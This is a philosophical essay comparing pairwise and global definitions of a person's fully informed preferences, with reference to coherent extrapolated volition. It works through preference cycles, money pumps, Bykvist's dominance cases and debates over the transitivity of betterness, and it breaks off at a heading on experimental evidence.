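# Pairwise and global idealisation of human preferences as targets for extrapolated value learning

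## What an idealised preference is, and two ways to define one

An idealised preference is one that a person would have under better conditions than her actual ones, usually with full information and sound reasoning. Moral philosophers and economists use such preferences to explain what is good for a person. On the simplest preference-based view, something is good for her if she wants it. On a *full-information account*, it is good for her if she would want it, or would want it for her actual self, if she were fully informed. Yudkowsky (2004) made a related proposal in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, that a very powerful AI should act on what humans would want if they knew more and thought better, where their wishes agree. Writers on coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) call the version for a single person her *personal CEV*.

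An account of this kind must specify how much the informed person knows. For example, a woman might be choosing between careers as a nurse, a translator or a farmer. *Pairwise idealisation* defines her preference between nursing and translating as the one she would have if she were fully informed about both. It treats each of the other two pairs the same way, starting each time from her as she is now. *Global idealisation* defines her preferences as the ranking she would give if she were informed about all three careers together. The two methods can give different answers, and they make very different demands on the informed person's mind.

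### Why philosophers turn to informed preferences

A thirsty person wants to drink from the glass in front of her because she thinks it holds water, but it holds bleach. Drinking would satisfy her preference and poison her, so a theory that equates her good with whatever she prefers gives the wrong answer. The example comes from a post on ideal-advisor theories by crazy88 and a co-author on the discussion forum LessWrong. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, uses a glass of poison instead, and adds a case in which he wants to see a man hanged but loses the wish on learning that the man is the defence attorney, not the accused. Ignorance can also keep people from wanting something good for them. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, imagines that he would love the taste of pineapple but has no desire for it because he has never tried it. In all these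 cases, the obvious fix is to ask what the person would want if she had the information she lacks.

Not everyone thinks the repair is necessary. In *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, Heathwood (2014) describes a man who longs for a slice of cherry pie but does not know that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. Heathwood suggests that eating the pie is good in itself for this man but bad for him all things considered, because the reaction will frustrate many of his other desires. The same reasoning applies to the bleach example. Poisoning would frustrate many of the drinker's actual desires, and a theorist can count those without inventing an informed self. In the pineapple example, Heathwood would presumably have to count a desire that arises only with the first bite.

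David Enoch's "Why Idealize?" (2005) raised a deeper worry, which Sobel sets out and tries to answer. If a person's desires are what make things good for her, why not use the desires she already has? Enoch compares idealisation to putting a fresh battery in a watch, which makes sense because the correct time doesn't depend on what the watch reads. If the reading determined the time, nobody would have a reason to improve the watch. Enoch argues that anyone who improves a person's desires before trusting them must likewise be assuming that things are good for her independently of her desires, and that her desires can detect this.

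Sobel replies that information helps a person grasp more accurately what an option would be like, and that desires shaped by this grasp have a better claim to authority. He compares this to a careful test of which ice cream flavour someone likes best. The organisers might cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry for each and vary the order of tasting. They can do this without knowing beforehand which flavour ought to win. This seems a good reason to inform a person about the options she is comparing, but it does not by itself support informing her about every other option too, as global idealisation requires.

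### Preferences, rankings and cycles

Terms from the theory of choice make the difference exact. A *preference relation* compares options two at a time, and x ≽ y means that a person likes x at least as much as y. She *strictly prefers* x to y, written x ≻ y, when x ≽ y holds but y ≽ x does not. If both hold, she is indifferent between x and y.

A person's preferences are *transitive* if, whenever she prefers x to y and y to z, she also prefers x to z. For example, if she prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, she also prefers tea to water. A *cycle* is a set of preferences that runs in a circle, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to water, and water to tea. Her preferences are *complete* if, for any two options, she either prefers one or is indifferent between them. A student has an *incomplete ranking* if she cannot say whether life as a surgeon would suit her better or worse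 than life as a cellist, and does not think the two equal either. This differs from indifference, because a slightly higher salary for surgeons would decide the matter for someone who was exactly indifferent, but may well not decide it for the student.

"Coherent" can have a weak or a strong sense. In the weak sense, preferences are coherent if they contain no cycles. Any finite set of options then includes at least one to which the person prefers nothing else in the set. (If she starts with any option and keeps moving to one she prefers, she never returns to an earlier option, so she must eventually stop.) The cycle of drinks includes no such option, because whichever drink she has, she prefers another. In the strong sense, coherent preferences form a complete and transitive ranking, in which every option has a place and ties are allowed. A theorist can then number the options so that a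 higher number always means a more preferred option.

Some preferences fall between these extremes. A person may have transitive preferences but not rank every pair of options. Or she may prefer tea to coffee and coffee to water but be indifferent between tea and water, in which case her preferences are not transitive but contain no cycle.

### The two definitions

Let S be the set of all the options open to a person, and let A be any selection from S. Write I(A) for the informed self who knows everything relevant about the options in A and knows about the rest only what the actual person knows now. The definitions are:

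- **Pairwise idealisation:** x is better than y for the person if and only if I({x, y}) strictly prefers x to y.
- **Global idealisation:** x is better than y for the person if and only if I(S) strictly prefers x to y.

The pairwise definition uses a separate informed self for each pair of options. A set of n options contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so three careers require three informed selves and 1,000 possible lives require 499,500. The global definition uses a single informed self, who has to know about all 1,000 lives.

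The two definitions coincide when S contains just two options, as in Yudkowsky's first example. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. If he knew what was in the boxes, he would ask for B, so his idealised preference is for B under both definitions.

The two definitions can disagree when there are three options. Suppose the woman choosing a career learns all about nursing and translating, and prefers translating because she likes its independence. Now suppose she also learns in depth what farming would be like. Considering its long solitary days, she finds that she cares about company far more than she had realised, and she now prefers nursing to translating. The pairwise definition therefore favours translating and the global definition favours nursing, even though she has the facts about both jobs in each case.

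One might object that the two definitions don't differ here, because if solitude matters so much to her, full information about translating should already have shown her that. The phrase "information about x" is vague enough to allow this objection. It could cover only what x would be like for the person as she approaches it now, or it could cover anything that would change her attitude to x, including what she could learn only from some third option. On the broader reading, the self informed about two options may have to learn about all of S, which would make pairwise idealisation the same as global idealisation. The definitions stay distinct only if there is a limit on what counts as information about a pair.

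A verdict on x and y is *stable under a third option* z if it does not change when the person is also informed about z. If every verdict stays the same as she learns about the remaining options one by one, then I({x, y}) and I(S) agree about every pair, so the choice of definition makes no difference unless a verdict changes.

The choice between the two definitions matters particularly for coherence. Suppose that rationality requires transitive preferences. If I(S) is rational, the global ranking contains no cycles, though it may leave some pairs uncompared. But the comparisons made by three rational pairwise selves can together form a cycle, because each self makes only one comparison, and a single comparison cannot violate transitivity.

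### Wants, advice and extrapolation

Both definitions need to specify whose life the informed self is thinking about, because what an informed person wants for herself can be a poor guide to what an uninformed person needs. In crazy88's second example, someone wants to see a film but does not know when it starts. It would be good for her to look up the session times, but her informed self already knows them and has no desire to look them up. Informing that self only about the two options, looking up the times and not looking them up, does not help, because she would still know what the search would reveal.

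James Griffin makes the same point about taste in *Well-Being* (1986), in a passage that Heathwood quotes. Griffin might want caviar if he had a trained palate, but giving it to him without one would not benefit him.

The usual remedy is to treat the informed self as an *ideal advisor* and count what she wants for the actual person, not what she wants for herself. The advisor knows the session times and wants the film-goer to look them up. In the definitions above, "I({x, y}) prefers x to y" becomes "I({x, y}) wants the actual person to have x rather than y", and likewise for I(S). So there are pairwise and global advisors as well as pairwise and global choosers.

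The remedy risks making the theory circular. Heathwood points out that an advisor might despise her ignorant counterpart and wish her ill. A theorist can stipulate that the advisor is benevolent, but being benevolent means wanting what is good for someone, and the theory was supposed to define what is good for someone.

*Idealisation*, in the broad sense, replaces a person's actual preferences with those she would have under better conditions. A theorist may simply stipulate these conditions, for example that she knows every fact and makes no mistakes in logic. *Extrapolation* starts from the person as she is and follows a specified process of change. The extrapolated self is the person who results, and, as crazy88 and their co-author note, she need not be ideal in any respect.

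The example of Fred and the boxes is close to the simplest case of extrapolation, because the process changes only one belief. Yudkowsky then makes Fred a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI and asks what code he would want an AI to run. Fred would need years of education before he could write any code, and he would write different programs depending on how his life went, so the result depends on how he is taught. Extrapolation can be used with either definition, because the process can be specified to teach Fred about two options or about all of them.

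### Where the alternatives enter

The philosopher Peter Railton gave the best-known statement of the ideal-advisor view in "Facts and Values" (1986). He holds that a person's good is whatever he would want himself to want if he considered his situation with full and vivid knowledge of it and of himself, and made no errors in thinking or in choosing means to his ends. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer 2011) arrives at this view and several revisions of it through a series of formulations, each responding to a problem with an earlier one.

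| Formulation | x is good for a person if and only if … | The trouble with it |
|---|---|---|
| A | she desires x | She may want a strong drug because she does not know its long-term effects. |
| B | she would desire x if she had full information about x and the implications of bringing it about | She might still know nothing about the alternatives. |
| C | she would desire x if she had information about all the lives available to her, could understand it, had experienced all those lives and were instrumentally rational | Her informed self may be too unlike her. An informed self who has learned to enjoy proving theorems is a poor guide for an uneducated labourer. |
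| D | her fully informed self, contemplating her situation, would want her to want x | A new desire with no basis in her own outlook would be a psychological rift, which a reasonable advisor would rarely want for her. |
| E | as D, but the advisor imagines that the person has all the advisor's information | Person and advisor become alike, which defeats the purpose of D. |
| F | as D, but the advisor assumes that the person knows what the advisor wants her to want | The advisor still has no standard for deciding what to want for her. |
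| G | as F, and the advisor could reasonably want this, being able to justify it to the person or to someone she could trust | Some apparent goods drop out, because the advisor cannot justify them. |

C adds information about the alternatives, which B lacks. Shemmer reports the usual reason, which is that a desire is not well grounded unless the person knows what else she could have had. He adds in a footnote that he is not sure the criticism is cogent, but doesn't elaborate. The step from B to C is large, since the person goes from knowing about one option to knowing about every life available to her. The series has no intermediate formulation on which she knows about x and one rival.

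All seven formulations define when x is *good*, but not when x is *better than* y. To get a ranking from B, a theorist would have to compare how strongly one self desires x with how strongly another self desires y, though neither self knows about both options. Pairwise idealisation avoids this comparison because a single self considers both options together.

From D onwards, the advisor has the same information as in C, and Shemmer changes only what the advisor does with it. The difficulties in the last rows therefore don't depend on the advisor knowing everything. Shemmer's example against G involves only two flavours of ice cream. A person has eaten only chocolate, while her informed self has also tasted vanilla and prefers it. Shemmer argues that the informed self cannot justify recommending vanilla, because vanilla is not a means to anything the actual person already wants. Vanilla would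 then not be part of her good, though most people would think it is. A pairwise advisor would face the same problem.

### What the main accounts support

The older accounts do not use the terms "pairwise" and "global", and several leave open which definition applies. John Stuart Mill comes nearest to the pairwise one. In *Utilitarianism* (1861) he holds that the more desirable of two pleasures is the one that all or almost all people with experience of both decidedly prefer, apart from any feeling of moral obligation. This resembles pairwise idealisation because the judges need experience of only the two pleasures they compare. It differs because Mill relies on many experienced people rather than an informed version of the person whose good is in question, and because they compare pleasures rather than whole lives.

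Sobel turns Mill's idea into a test for one person. If she prefers x to y for its own sake while fully acquainted with both, then x does more for her well-being. On its own, this test is very close to the pairwise definition, but Sobel presents it as the root of the full-information account, which he describes as constructing one privileged standpoint for the agent. Mill does not say in this passage whether a judge of two pleasures must also know a third, so the passage is consistent with the pairwise definition but does not commit him to it.

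Henry Sidgwick's *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, can be read in more than one way. In the passage that Heathwood quotes, a person's good is what he would desire if he had a perfect forecast, "emotional as well as intellectual", of what attaining it would be like. This resembles Shemmer's formulation B, in which the person is informed about the object of desire but not about its rivals. In the passage that crazy88 and the co-author quote, the person foresees the consequences "of all the different [actions] open to him", which makes the idealisation global. Sidgwick formulated the view carefully but, as Heathwood notes, did not finally endorse it.

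In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls identifies a person's good with the plan of life they would choose after careful reflection, if they knew all the relevant facts and had reviewed what it would be like to live out each available plan. The account is global in structure because one person considers many plans and chooses one. But Rawls's word is "reviewed", and a person can review plans one at a time, so his definition doesn't require them to hold every plan vividly in mind at once.

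The economist John Harsanyi also describes a single informed person. He defines a person's rational wants as the preferences they would have if they had all the relevant factual information, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. The natural reading is global, since one person holds all these preferences. The word "relevant" leaves a little doubt, because the information relevant to a choice between nursing and translating might or might not include the facts about farming.

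Railton's advisor likewise occupies one standpoint, from which he is informed about himself and his circumstances. Railton's account is therefore also global if a person's circumstances include the options open to him, which seems a fair assumption.

Richard Brandt's account is harder to classify as pairwise or global. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he calls a desire rational if it would survive or result from "cognitive psychotherapy", his term for repeatedly and vividly confronting a person's desires with relevant information. Sobel lists him among the philosophers who developed or endorsed the full-information account, but Brandt's definition applies to desires one at a time and doesn't compare options.

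In the passage about caviar, Griffin considers what would happen if he "fully appreciated the nature of all possible objects of desire". This information is fully global. But Griffin is warning against giving people the objects of such perfected desires, and the passage does not show that he would let a fully informed self rank their options for them.

None of these seven authors states the pairwise definition, and the clearest texts lean towards the global one. Loughran gives an explicit pairwise version in *Three Rival Versions of Nonmoral Goodness*. He suggests analysing a person's good as roughly what she would choose "over any rather than over all" of its competitors, if she fully knew both options in each pair. The good is whatever beats each rival in turn, so his analysis identifies a winner but not a full ranking. If the comparisons form a cycle that includes every option, nothing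 qualifies as her good.

### The appeal of each definition

Loughran proposed pairwise idealisation to avoid requiring one mind to be aware of everything about every option at once, which is impossible. A pairwise informed self has to know only two ways of life well, which people can manage at least sometimes. People change careers, move between countries, and leave or join religions, and their testimony is some evidence of what an informed self would prefer. Whether I({x, y}) prefers x to y does not depend on what else is in S, so discovering a new option also leaves earlier comparisons unchanged and only adds new ones. Under the global definition, a new option means a new informed self, who may reverse any earlier verdict.

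Loughran himself doubted that an enormously long series of comparisons by a single agent was any closer to human capacity than knowing everything at once. The definition above partly answers this doubt by assigning a fresh self to each pair, so that nobody has to live through the whole series. This means giving up the assumption that one person makes all the comparisons.

Global idealisation keeps that assumption, and its main attraction is that all the verdicts come from a single point of view. *Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati 1995) criticises this ideal but describes it as a familiar one. People imagine a bird's-eye standpoint that would take in all their possible lives and the outlook they would have in each. The informed self can then weigh nursing against translating in the same frame of mind in which she weighs translating against farming. If she finds that her preferences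 run in a circle, she can reconsider them, which no pairwise self can do. She also knows which lives she would give up with each choice, and it is reasonable to want that knowledge before deciding. All of this depends on such a person being possible, which many critics of full-information accounts doubt.

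## How comparisons of pairs can form a cycle

Pairwise idealisation does not require a mind that knows every option, but its separate comparisons can form a cycle. Many philosophers hold that "better than" cannot be cyclic. If they are right, the pairwise definition must be wrong about any person whose informed selves disagree in this way.

### Three lives and three informed selves

In an invented example, a woman can lead one of three lives, A, B or C. Each offers some amount of calm, service to other people, and craft, meaning the satisfaction of skilled work.

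| Life | Calm | Service | Craft |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 4 |

Suppose that learning about a life makes the value that life scores highest on vivid to her. Learning about A makes calm vivid, learning about B makes service vivid, and learning about C makes craft vivid. Suppose also that an informed self adds up the scores for the vivid values and ignores the rest.

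The self who knows about A and B counts calm and service. She gives A a score of 5 and B a score of 3, so she prefers A. The self who knows about B and C counts service and craft, and prefers B by 5 to 4. The self who knows about A and C counts calm and craft, and prefers C by 6 to 3. On the pairwise definition, A is better for the woman than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A, even though each informed self has added correctly.

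The self who knows about all three lives counts all three values. Her totals are 5 for A, 5 for B and 6 for C, so she picks C and is indifferent between A and B. A no longer scores higher than B, because B offers some craft and A offers none. B scored slightly higher than C before, but scores slightly lower once calm counts as well.

If every informed self appreciated every value in the lives she knew about, each comparison would use the totals of 5, 5 and 6, and there would be no cycle. The example therefore relies on information changing what a person cares about or notices, as well as what she believes. This seems realistic, because people often don't realise they value something until they see a life full of it. Experiments are needed to find out whether real comparisons form cycles.

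### The order of comparison and the money pump

People often choose among many options by comparing them two at a time. Temkin (2014), in *Rethinking the Good*, describes a buyer with a shortlist of seven cars. She test-drives two, discards the worse one, compares the winner with the next car, and is left with one car after six comparisons. The method works only if no discarded car is better than the final winner. Transitivity guarantees this, and most buyers rely on it without noticing.

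The woman's three lives have no such guarantee, and the result depends on which pair she considers first.

| First pair | Winner | Next opponent | Final winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | C | C |
| B and C | B | A | A |
| A and C | C | B | B |

Whichever life she leaves until last will win. Anyone who sets the order of her comparisons can therefore choose her life for her without changing any of her verdicts. She could avoid this by making all three comparisons before deciding, but then she would find that every life loses to one of the others.

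The *money pump* is the best-known argument that circular preferences are irrational. Suppose the woman is leading life A and a broker can move her to another life for a fee, which every informed self counts as a loss of half a point. The broker offers her C in place of A, then B in place of C, then A in place of B. The pairwise verdicts favour these moves by 3, 1 and 2 points, so each is worth the fee. After three moves she is back in life A, having paid fees worth a point and a half, and the broker can start again.

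Handfield (2014) lays out the following argument in *Rational Choice and the Transitivity of Betterness*. If betterness is not transitive, rationality might require someone to accept a series of trades like this one. But accepting the series is plainly irrational, so betterness must be transitive.

Temkin denies the first premise, which assumes that a rational person always takes the best option on offer at the moment. Handfield calls this rule *local maximisation*. It is a poor rule, since someone who followed it would never give up smoking or study for an exam. A person who saw the whole series of trades coming could refuse them. Handfield replies that foresight is not always enough, citing Wlodek Rabinowicz, who showed that people with circular preferences can lose money even when they reason backwards from the last offer they expect.

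In *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, Peter Baumann (2022) also replies that the argument assumes people can always avoid circular preferences, which is the point in dispute. He further observes that intransitive indifference is much more widely accepted in the literature than intransitive preference. For example, a coffee drinker cannot taste one extra grain of sugar, so she is indifferent between any two cups that differ by a grain, yet she prefers an unsweetened cup to one with 10,000 grains. If a money pump built on her indifference does not show that she is irrational, Baumann sees no reason why the ordinary money pump should. However, a person who is indifferent between two cups has no reason to pay for an exchange, which weakens the comparison.

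The claim that circular preferences may be unavoidable is stronger in the woman's case, because she did not choose what her informed selves would prefer and nobody could reasonably blame her for it. But the pairwise definition is supposed to state what is good for her, which does not depend on whether she is to blame. According to the definition, each of the three moves improved her life, apart from a fee too small to matter. Yet together they left her in the same life with less money, which is worse on any view.

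Handfield also considers a more far-sighted rule, *global maximisation*. A person who follows it looks at every option she could end up with and picks one that no other is better than. This protects her from the broker, but in a cycle every option is worse than some other, so she cannot use the rule to choose. Baumann accepts this consequence. He thinks that she should just pick something, and that rationality offers no further guidance. This seems tolerable for the three lives above, since their totals are so close. It would be much harder to accept if one of the options in the cycle were terrible.

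### Preferences that depend on the life she leads

The three-lives example limits what each informed self knows. Krister Bykvist found that a cycle can also arise from a limit on whose preferences count. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (2007), he imagines a philosopher who can either take a teaching job in Oxford or become a professional folk fiddler in Sweden, and who will come to prefer whichever life he chooses. In his second example, the reverse happens, and a woman will wish she were single if she marries and wish she were married if she does not. It is hard to tell which life is better for either of them, since the answer seems to depend on which life they lead.

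Two lives look easier to compare when a person would prefer the same one whichever she was leading. Under a principle that Bykvist calls *Dominance*, that life is better for her. This is hard to deny for anyone who thinks that preferences determine what is better for a person.

Bykvist then considers a person with three possible lives, whose ranking of them depends on which one she leads.

| If she leads | She ranks the lives, best first |
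|---|---|
| life 1 | 3, 1, 2 |
| life 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| life 3 | 2, 3, 1 |

She would prefer life 1 to life 2 if she were leading either of them, so by Dominance life 1 is better for her than life 2. She would also prefer life 2 to life 3 if she were leading either of those, and life 3 to life 1 if she were leading either of those, so life 2 is better for her than life 3, and life 3 is better for her than life 1. These comparisons form a cycle even though her preferences are transitive in every life she might lead.

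The cycle arises because Dominance uses a different pair of standpoints for each comparison and leaves out the third, from which she has the opposite preference. In life 3, for example, she prefers life 2 to life 1. Three voters with these three rankings would produce the same cycle by majority vote. Pairwise idealisation has a similar structure, because it also changes the judge with each pair.

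Bykvist doubts that further idealisation, such as giving her more information, would make her possible selves agree. He stipulates that all the preferences in his model are already internally coherent. A bachelor who learns that he would not value marriage once he was married may well stop wanting to marry, but only if he wants to be married on condition that he goes on wanting it. A man who thinks marriage is sacred wants to be married even if he stops wanting it, and someone can likewise want to be honest in future even if he stops caring about honesty. A theorist could guarantee agreement by defining ideal desires as desires for whatever is objectively desirable, but then the person's desires would not help explain what is good for her.

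Bykvist raises a separate problem for Dominance that arises with only two lives. Many desire theorists want to explain when a life is good for someone, as well as when one life is better than another. The natural principle, which he calls *World-Bound Well-Being*, is that a life is good for a person if and only if she would favour it while leading it. In the following case, positive numbers mean that she favours a life, negative numbers that she disfavours it, and zero that she is neutral.

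| If she leads | Attitude to life 1 | Attitude to life 2 |
|---|---|---|
| life 1 | 0 | −2 |
| life 2 | 8 | 6 |

She would be neutral about life 1 while leading it, so it is not good for her. She would favour life 2 while leading it, so it is good for her. A life that is not good for her cannot be better for her than one that is. But she would prefer life 1 to life 2 whichever life she led, so Dominance implies that life 1 is better. The two principles therefore contradict each other. The argument uses only the signs of the numbers and their order within each row, so it does not require comparing the strength of her feelings across lives.

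Bykvist gives up Dominance and instead compares how much a person would favour each life while leading it. Another of his cases supports this choice. A person would detest both of her possible lives equally if she led the first, and would love both equally if she led the second. She is indifferent between the two lives either way, so a theorist who relied only on her preferences between them would have to call them equally good, even though she would hate living the first and love living the second.

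Pairwise idealisation relies on one informed self who starts from the person as she is now, so it does not depend on Dominance, and Bykvist's contradiction does not refute it. But the pairwise definition allows a similar conflict. The self informed about two lives might prefer the one the person would be indifferent to over the one she would enjoy, perhaps because of an ideal she holds now.

### A condition that prevents cycles

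Pairwise verdicts need not run in circles. Two assumptions are enough to make them transitive, and the proof is short. It is an original derivation for this discussion and does not come from any of the works cited. Take any three options x, y and z, and suppose that:

- the self informed about all three, I({x, y, z}), has transitive preferences;
- the verdict on each pair is stable under a third option, so that the self informed about the pair and the self informed about all three agree on it.

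Now suppose that x is better than y and y is better than z on the pairwise definition. It follows that x is better than z:

1. I({x, y}) prefers x to y. By stability under z, I({x, y, z}) also prefers x to y.
2. I({y, z}) prefers y to z. By stability under x, I({x, y, z}) also prefers y to z.
3. I({x, y, z}) has transitive preferences, so she prefers x to z.
4. By stability under y, I({x, z}) must agree with her about x and z. So I({x, z}) prefers x to z, which means that x is better than z on the pairwise definition.

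Transitivity rules out cycles of every length. If ten lives formed a cycle, with each better than the next and the last better than the first, transitivity would also make the first better than the last. The self informed about those two lives would then have to prefer each to the other, which is impossible.

The proof requires no informed self to know more than three options. If a person has 1,000 possible lives, her pairwise verdicts are coherent as long as the two assumptions hold for every set of three lives. There are 166,167,000 such sets, too many for anyone to check, but a defender of pairwise idealisation can still hope for coherence without assuming that anyone could know all 1,000 lives at once.

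In the example of calm, service and craft, the first assumption holds because the self who knows all three lives ranks them by their totals. The second assumption fails for two of the three pairs.

The two assumptions are sufficient but not necessary for coherence. Suppose C's score for craft is 6 instead of 4. C now beats B by 6 to 5 and A by 8 to 3, while A still beats B by 5 to 3. The pairwise ranking is transitive, with C first, A second and B third, even though A's lead over B still disappears when the woman learns about C.

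Coherence does not ensure agreement with the global definition either. When there are only three options and every pairwise verdict is stable, the two definitions must agree, because there is nothing left to learn. With four options they can disagree even if both assumptions hold. Suppose, again as an illustration, that travel joins the list of values and that the woman has these four lives to choose from:

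| Life | Calm | Service | Craft | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| G | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

As before, learning about a life makes vivid the value it is best at. The self who knows about D and E counts calm and service, and prefers D by 9 to 6. If she also learns about F, craft becomes vivid and D's lead shrinks to 9 to 8. Learning about G instead makes travel vivid and gives the same score. Her preference for D over E is therefore stable under either third option. The other preferences are stable too, because D and E always beat F and G, and F always beats G. The pairwise ranking is therefore D, E, F, G. But the self who knows about all four lives counts all four values, and she prefers E to D by 10 to 9.

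Here learning about two lives that she would never choose reverses her ranking of the best two. The global verdict looks more trustworthy, since E offers craft and travel, which the self who knew only about D and E overlooked. If learning about F and G had simply given her new tastes, the pairwise verdict might be the better guide to what is good for her as she is. The coherence of the pairwise ranking does not show which of these has happened.

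### Must betterness be transitive?

A cycle counts against pairwise idealisation only if betterness cannot form a cycle. The philosopher John Broome argues that it cannot, because "better than" is a comparative like "taller than" and means having more goodness. If one thing has more goodness than a second, and the second has more than a third, the first must have more than the third. If Broome is right, the pairwise definition of betterness is false of anyone whose informed selves disagree in a way that produces a cycle.

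Temkin has developed the best-known case against transitivity. He asks audiences to choose between a pain and a slightly milder pain that lasts two, three or five times as long. Almost everyone thinks the shorter pain is better. He then describes two very long lives. One contains fifteen mosquito bites a month and, at some point, two years of excruciating torture that the person afterwards forgets. The other contains sixteen bites a month and no torture. Almost everyone prefers the second life, however long the lives last.

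These answers conflict if betterness is transitive. Consider a sequence that starts with the torture and at each step replaces the pain with one that is slightly milder but much longer. According to the first answer, every step makes things worse. After enough steps the pain is no worse than one extra mosquito bite a month, so by transitivity the torture must be better than the extra bite, which contradicts the second answer. Temkin informally estimates from lecture audiences that well over 95% of the thousands of people he has asked give these answers. Their intuitions are about extraordinarily long lives, which people may not be able to imagine accurately.

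Temkin traces the conflict to two views of value. On the *Internal Aspects View*, how good an outcome is depends only on its own features. Each outcome can then have a score, and betterness is transitive because "greater than" is transitive for numbers. On the *Essentially Comparative View*, which factors matter in judging an outcome, and how much, can depend on what it is compared with. For example, duration might matter a lot when comparing two similar pains, but much less when comparing torture with a mosquito bite. If so, we have no reason to expect betterness to be transitive.

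Temkin grants that Broome may use "better" for a relation that is transitive by definition. But he thinks another sense matters more for deciding what to do. In this sense, A is better than B if there is most reason to rank A above B, given everything relevant to comparing those two. Whether this relation is transitive depends on what value is like, so no definition can settle it. Temkin once concluded that transitivity fails. He now claims only that transitivity and the two common answers cannot all be right, and is undecided about which to give up.

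The cycle of lives A, B and C has the form that Temkin describes, since craft counts when the woman compares B with C but not when she compares A with B. But his view does little to defend pairwise idealisation. On the Essentially Comparative View, a factor is left out of a comparison because it is irrelevant to that comparison, whereas the woman leaves craft out when comparing A with B only because the self who knows about those two lives has not come to care about it. A defender would have to argue that B's craft makes no difference to whether B is better for her than A, which is hard to believe.

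Baumann points out that it is no surprise if preferences form a cycle when the criteria change from pair to pair. He therefore gives an example in which the criteria stay the same. Fred is choosing lunch and cares about taste and price. He can have pizza for $2, spaghetti for $4 or saltimbocca, a veal dish, for $6. An extra $2 means almost nothing to him, so he prefers spaghetti to pizza and saltimbocca to spaghetti. An extra $4 does matter to him, so he prefers pizza to saltimbocca.

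Baumann assigns numbers to the differences between the meals. For Fred, each step up in taste adds 0.3 and the extra $2 subtracts 0.001, for a net gain of 0.299. Going from saltimbocca back to pizza loses 0.6 in taste but gains 0.799 in money, for a net gain of 0.199. If each meal had a fixed score for price, the losses on the two small steps would have to add up to the 0.799 gained on the way back, but they total only 0.002. Baumann concludes that meals have no such scores. In his view, something can be desirable to a person only in comparison with something else.

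Fred's case also threatens global idealisation, because he knows everything relevant about all three lunches and his preferences still form a cycle. Baumann argues that nobody can look at three options and see which is best, because preference is always between two. If that is true, the self informed about every option would also have to compare them in pairs, and her preferences might form a cycle too. Baumann claims that such preferences can be rational, but he does not commit himself to the view that "better than" can also form a cycle. Someone could rationally prefer an option without knowing that it was worse. A full-information account cannot allow this for an informed person, because it holds that whatever she prefers is better for her.

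Daniel Muñoz (2022) shows in *Sources of Transitivity* that the Internal Aspects View is not enough to secure transitivity either. He argues that fixed values can still produce a cycle if they have several dimensions and the rule for combining them is not simple addition. His main example is a rule on which one thing is better than another if it is better in most respects. Suppose that the self who knows all about the first three lives, A, B and C, follows this rule and counts calm, service and craft in every comparison. She prefers A to C because it has more calm and service, C to B because it has more calm and craft, and B to A because it has more service and craft. These preferences form another cycle, which runs in the opposite direction from the pairwise one.

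Muñoz finds this rule implausible because it ignores how large the differences are. But the rule shows that full information does not by itself make a person's preferences transitive. The global definition yields a coherent ranking only if the fully informed self combines her values in a suitable way. The proof above relies on a similar assumption about each self who knows three lives.

In a second paper defending transitivity, *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity* (2016), Handfield suggests that betterness is relative to the set of available options, so A may be better than B when only those two are available and worse when C is available too. Betterness can still be transitive within each set, and a cycle appears only when someone combines verdicts from different sets. Handfield thinks transitivity within a set is the kind that matters for choice, since it guarantees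 that at least one available option is not worse than any other. He concedes that a person could then no longer carry conclusions from one set of options to another.

This proposal suits the global definition, which always uses the full set of options, but not the pairwise one. On the pairwise definition, whether A is better than B depends on A, B and the person, not on what else is available. Handfield notes that a relation of this kind can genuinely violate transitivity, and he invents an example. One object is "more ertnog" than another if it is at least two inches taller or, when their heights are closer than that, if it is heavier. Suppose three people are 70, 71 and 72 inches tall and weigh 180, 170 and 160 pounds. The first is more ertnog than the second, the second more than the third, and the third more than the first. A change in the available options cannot explain this cycle,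 or a cycle of pairwise verdicts.

A defender might instead relabel the verdicts, so that A is "better in the eyes of the self who knows about A and B". The three verdicts would then no longer concern a single relation, so they would not form a circle. Bosco (2020) distinguishes this kind of case, where transitivity does not apply, from a relation that really is intransitive. But as Baumann observes about a similar proposal, relabelling removes transitivity along with the circle, since verdicts on two pairs then imply nothing about a third, and the woman would still not know which life is better for her.

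Handfield has a more promising suggestion for Temkin's series of pains. He lists twelve experiences, from a month of excruciating torture to many years of a mosquito bite, with food poisoning, flu and migraine in between. If betterness formed a cycle here, every option would be worse than some other, and a person might as well choose at random. But they could then end up choosing the torture, which would be absurd. Baumann allows cycles only among options that are all good or all bad, so that a bad option can never be better than a good one. This restriction does not rule out a cycle here, because every option on the list is bad.

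Handfield would give up the claim that every step on the list makes things worse, which combines eleven separate claims. He imagines a man who accepts most of them but cannot decide between years of flu and years of migraine. Whichever he has, the man is reluctant to swap it for the other, even with a small bonus. This suggests that he does not regard the two as equal and that his ranking is incomplete. If his ranking has at least two such gaps, it can be transitive and still place torture below mosquito bites. One gap is not enough, because the remaining comparisons would then determine the missing one.

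The same reasoning applies to lives A, B and C. If a theorist withdraws only the verdict that B is better than C, the verdicts that C is better than A and that A is better than B still stand. Transitivity then makes C better than B, so the pair is still ranked. To leave any pair of the three lives unranked, the theorist must withdraw at least two of the three verdicts.

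## How people's comparisons behave in experiments

The woman with three possible lives was invented, so her example shows only that a cycle could happen. Psychologists and economists have looked for cycles in real choices since the 1950s. None of the studies below is the ideal experiment, in which a person learns all about two lives, chooses between them, and then starts afresh with another pair. The subjects were ordinary people, mostly students, choosing between small gambles, cheap goods or imaginary people described in a few words. Informed selves might choose more consistently because they would have less need to guess or take shortcuts, or less consistently because lives differ in far more ways than gambles do.

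### Imaginary spouses and real gambles

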